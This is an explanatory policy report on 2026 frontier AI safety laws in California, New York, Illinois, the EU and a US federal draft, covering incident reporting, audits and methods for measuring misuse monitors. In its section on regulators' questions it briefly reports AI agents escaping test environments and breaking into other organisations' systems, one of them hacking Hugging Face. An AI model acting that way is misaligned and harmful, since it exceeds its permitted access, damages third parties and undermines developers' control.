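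### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). Its main requirement, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, is that a large developer "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for handling catastrophic risks.

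California's SB 53 requires a developer to "comply with" its own safety framework, which makes the company's promises legal duties. Before the law, a developer that broke its framework risked mainly embarrassment. Now the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The law firm Akerman compares the similar Illinois law to securities regulation, under which a company must tell investors the truth but the government does not judge whether its shares are a good buy. The comparison fits the duty to publish a plan but understates the duty to follow it. A company that ignores its own cautious plan has broken the law even if it described its conduct honestly.

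These laws cover very few companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, all three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. In California, only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework.

The laws also cover a narrow range of harm. California's threshold for a catastrophe is serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. The model must also contribute to the harm in particular ways. For Illinois, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) lists weapons assistance, autonomous attacks and escape from the developer's control, and California's list is much the same. The laws clearly cover a terrorist who uses a model to make a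 biological weapon, but probably not a criminal who closely directs a model during an ordinary network intrusion, because that attack is not autonomous. They also mostly exclude fraud, influence campaigns and intimate images.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) found that the act largely matches California's law, with minor but meaningful differences. The act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes, so the bad publicity from a lawsuit may deter it more than the penalty.

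Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure and whistleblower provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, but developers have until 1 January 2028 to meet the duties on frameworks and audits. From then on, independent auditors must check each year whether a developer follows its own framework. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, notes that no other US jurisdiction requires such audits. New York's legislature had passed a similar clause, but it was dropped during negotiations that the industry strongly influenced.

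John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three laws and finds that they share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey thinks mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This is a stronger argument against telling developers which methods to use than against requiring them to pass a jailbreak-resistance test.

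### The federal draft

Congress has not passed a comparable law. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act to collect comments before formally introducing it (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The 269-page draft would require frontier developers to report to the government and submit to third-party audits, according to a summary by Samp, Tobey and colleagues in *US Federal*. It would also protect whistleblowers and create civil penalties.

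In exchange, it would block state laws on AI development for three years, Roll Call (2026) reported. States could then enforce less of their own frontier legislation, but developers in California and New York would face mandatory audits for the first time. The effect on misuse safeguards would depend on whether federal auditors had to test them or only check the paperwork.

ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers expect the draft to fail because of opposition from parts of the industry and members of Congress. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) adds that the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. President Trump had signed an order days earlier setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies.

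| Regime | Who is covered | What it demands on misuse | Main form | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce severe risks, including from use | Management | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign | Robust safeguards and monitoring after release | Management, with a vague outcome | Voluntary |
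| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; full duties for large ones | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks | Management and disclosure | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as California | Management and disclosure | Begins January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The same, with yearly outside audits | Management and disclosure | Begins January 2027; audits from 2028 |
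| Great American AI Act | Frontier developers | Report to the government and accept outside audits | Management and disclosure | Draft, not introduced |

None of these regimes specifies when developers should report a threatening user to the police, though China's existing rules do. Canada's Bill C-34 would at least require developers to disclose their criteria for reporting.

### Incident reports

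The most exact deadlines in these laws are for reporting incidents that have already happened. Under the Code of Practice, a developer has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A California Assembly (2025) committee analysis gives SB 53's reporting deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

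The difference in scope matters more than the difference in deadlines. A shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge would not count as a catastrophe under California's law, because there were fewer than 50 victims and the chatbot did not act in any of the listed ways. A signatory would have to report a similar attack in the EU once it suspected with "reasonable likelihood" that its model had contributed to a death, even indirectly.

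An EU report must eventually include a root-cause analysis that covers the inputs that produced the harmful output and any failure of the safeguards. It must also describe any related patterns the developer found while monitoring the model. The report could therefore reveal a lot about a monitor that failed, but it could also disclose a user's messages to the authorities, although developers must redact reports where other EU law requires it.

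Incident reports cannot show how much misuse a developer missed, because reporting deadlines start only when the developer learns that its model was involved. A company with poor monitoring may have little to report and look safer than one that investigates thoroughly. The Code reduces this problem by making signatories check police reports, news and social media as well as their own logs.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, according to the California Legislature's summary of SB 53, so the public may never see the details. Some secrecy is sensible because a full account of a successful jailbreak would help others repeat it, but outsiders then depend on what the state chooses to publish.

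### Regulators' questions and auditors' checks

The AI Office can check compliance before an incident occurs. Signatories give it a report on each model before release, describing every safeguard and its limitations. The public receives at most a summary. The Office can then request more information, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as the first of three escalating powers. A developer that replies with incomplete or misleading information can be fined.

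The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the questions covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

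The requests followed two incidents in which the companies' own models broke into other organisations' systems. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Neither incident was misuse, so they do not show how the Office would handle a developer that failed to notice criminal customers. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, also reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

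A Commission spokesman warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would not reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The Office also needs staff who can understand the answers. The experts who led the safety chapter's drafting recommended in 2025 that the Office's AI safety unit grow to 100 staff. They had designed the chapter for about five to 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that broad definitions burden fairly harmless models. A broad definition would also spread a small regulator's inspectors over too many companies.

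Auditors could take on some of this work, but the Illinois audits will only check whether a developer follows its own framework. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to screening all biology conversations with a classifier. An auditor can confirm that the classifier runs on all of them, and so could catch a gap like the one at TD Bank. But a classifier that misses half of the dangerous requests would still pass, unless the developer had also committed to catching a minimum share of them.

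The Code goes further by requiring developers to test any safeguard that their argument for a model's safety depends on. The evaluations must test whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has got around it, and how likely it is to weaken. A developer that relies on monitoring across accounts to justify releasing a model should therefore have to test that monitoring. Qualified outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is no riskier than an earlier safe model or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none.

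### Employees and resident evaluators

People inside the company may know about failures long before an auditor does. A reviewer might notice that nobody reads the queue at weekends, or that managers have raised a threshold to save money. SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers or violations if their job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not help an outside contractor who reviews chats, or an employee worried about a threat to one person. General employment law might cover some of these cases.

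The EU Code is weaker on whistleblower protection. It mentions not retaliating against whistleblowers only as one example of a healthy risk culture. The lead drafters saw this as a gap and asked the AI Office to create its own channel where people could report anonymously.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company can look for problems without risking their careers. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

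Anthropic compared the METR staff to bank examiners who work on the premises, but bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. OpenAI's evaluators work within an agreed scope, so they could have broad access to the company without a mandate to examine its misuse monitoring. Neither announcement shows that anyone has measured how much misuse the monitors miss.

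The EU Code more strictly limits a developer's power to delay publication. Under its vulnerability disclosure policy, a signatory may not hold up an outside evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days unless, for example, publishing them would materially increase the risk. It must also give some evaluators free access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. Testing these versions helps evaluators find out what the model could do for a criminal, but they need to test the complete service, including its account checks and investigators, to learn whether the developer would catch the criminal.

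### Measuring a monitor without reading users' chats

All these checks can reveal that a monitor is missing, switched off or badly run. Its recall is much harder to determine, and estimating it by reading a random sample of unflagged chats would be intrusive and impractical. In the worked example of a monitoring queue, the two automated checks missed 190 of the day's 1,000 harmful conversations. Those 190 were among almost 100 million others, so an auditor would have to read more than five million private conversations to find about ten of them.

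Auditors could instead open ordinary accounts, act out misuse from a script, and count how often the developer noticed. Some scripts could spread a phishing project over several sessions or several accounts. If the developer caught 70 of 100 such projects, its recall on projects of this kind would probably be between 60 and 78%. Auditors could also run harmless accounts, such as ones imitating a novelist or a virologist, to see how many the developer wrongly restricted. Because the auditors would write the conversations themselves, the test would not expose any user's private text.

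The developer must not know which accounts belong to auditors, and the auditors need legal permission because policies such as OpenAI's ban "unsolicited safety testing". The Code of Practice forbids signatories from retaliating against evaluators for their testing, but a rule for planted accounts would have to let the developer ban them, since a ban can show that the monitor works. The method's main weakness is that it measures recall only on the kinds of misuse the auditors thought of.

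A second method uses real cases but needs only counts. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Let A be the number of misuse operations that the developer's monitor found, B the number that independent sources found, such as other companies, victims and the police, and m the number that both found. Then

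- recall of the monitor ≈ m ÷ B
- total number of operations ≈ A × B ÷ m

Suppose the monitor found 300 operations in a year, outside sources found 50, and 20 were on both lists. The monitor caught 20 of the 50 operations found by outside sources, so its recall is about 40%, which implies a total of about 750 operations. The developer's staff could match the cases, and the auditor would need to see only the three numbers and enough of the process to trust them.

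The estimate assumes that being on one list does not make an operation more likely to be on the other. In practice, careless criminals are easier for everyone to find, so m will be too large and the estimate will overstate the monitor's recall. The developer must also exclude any case that it found only because of an outside tip. The result is best treated as an upper limit on recall, though a regulator could still learn a lot from an upper limit of 40%.

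Sealed hardware could provide a more independent second list. An auditor would send its own classifier into the protected part of the machine, run it on the stored logs, and receive only the number of conversations that both classifiers flagged and the number that each flagged alone. Someone would still have to judge how many flags were correct. Auditors could ask flagged users for permission to read the disputed exchange, which might suit people appealing a ban. Guilty users would often refuse, so this method would work better for finding wrongful bans than for measuring precision.

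No law yet requires any of these tests. Under the Code, signatories must check whether their safeguards work, which gives the AI Office grounds to ask them for planted-account results, at least for weapons and large cyberattacks. In Illinois, an auditor could insist on them only if the developer had promised them in its framework.

### Stronger rules or fewer

Some people who supported the current laws also find disclosure too weak. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 and that the final version dropped provisions on safety and liability. A Democratic House commission complained that the federal draft "does not meet the enormity" of the situation, according to McGuireWoods (2026).

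California's government now shares part of this criticism. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. In the same order, he told state agencies to speed up the implementation of two recent laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence.

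The recommendations followed on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state, rather than the companies, "should set baseline standards", and independent testers should check models throughout training and use. Companies would report more incidents and prepare verified ways to shut their models down. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, also included outside audits and a shutdown capability.

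Baseline standards would matter most for misuse, because a developer could no longer satisfy the law by following its own weak plan. For example, California could set a minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks. But the recommendations respond mainly to models that escaped from tests, and the governor's summary does not mention monitoring users. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) likewise describes the recommendations as a proposal about safety standards, oversight and shutdowns.

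*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from the same month (Ziosi, 2026), defends SB 53 as a first step. Governments that act early may lock in bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies design their own practices while they supply evidence for later rules, and by giving public bodies a way to verify their claims. According to the report, California still needs better evaluators and enough information about serious incidents.

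This defence works only if the state verifies the claims, and few people have the skills to do so. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a small field, but they make independence standards for auditors more important.

Other critics think there are already too many laws. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues for a single federal statute that overrides state rules, because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, from the startup lobbying group Engine, notes that Connecticut has also passed a law covering frontier developers.

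The burden on startups is small for now, since California's main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. Large developers face several laws, but the laws are similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus across states and countries on published safety frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) adds that California, New York and Illinois all let developers meet some state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. Fragmentation will become a more serious concern if states start to set their own passing scores, because a developer might then have to tune one classifier to several tests.

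Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that California lawmakers introduced bills on independent oversight of frontier developers and on AI that improves itself on the first day of the new legislative session in December. The federal draft could conflict with some of these requirements if Congress adopted it as written. Nobody has formally introduced the draft yet, and the next Congress begins on 3 January.
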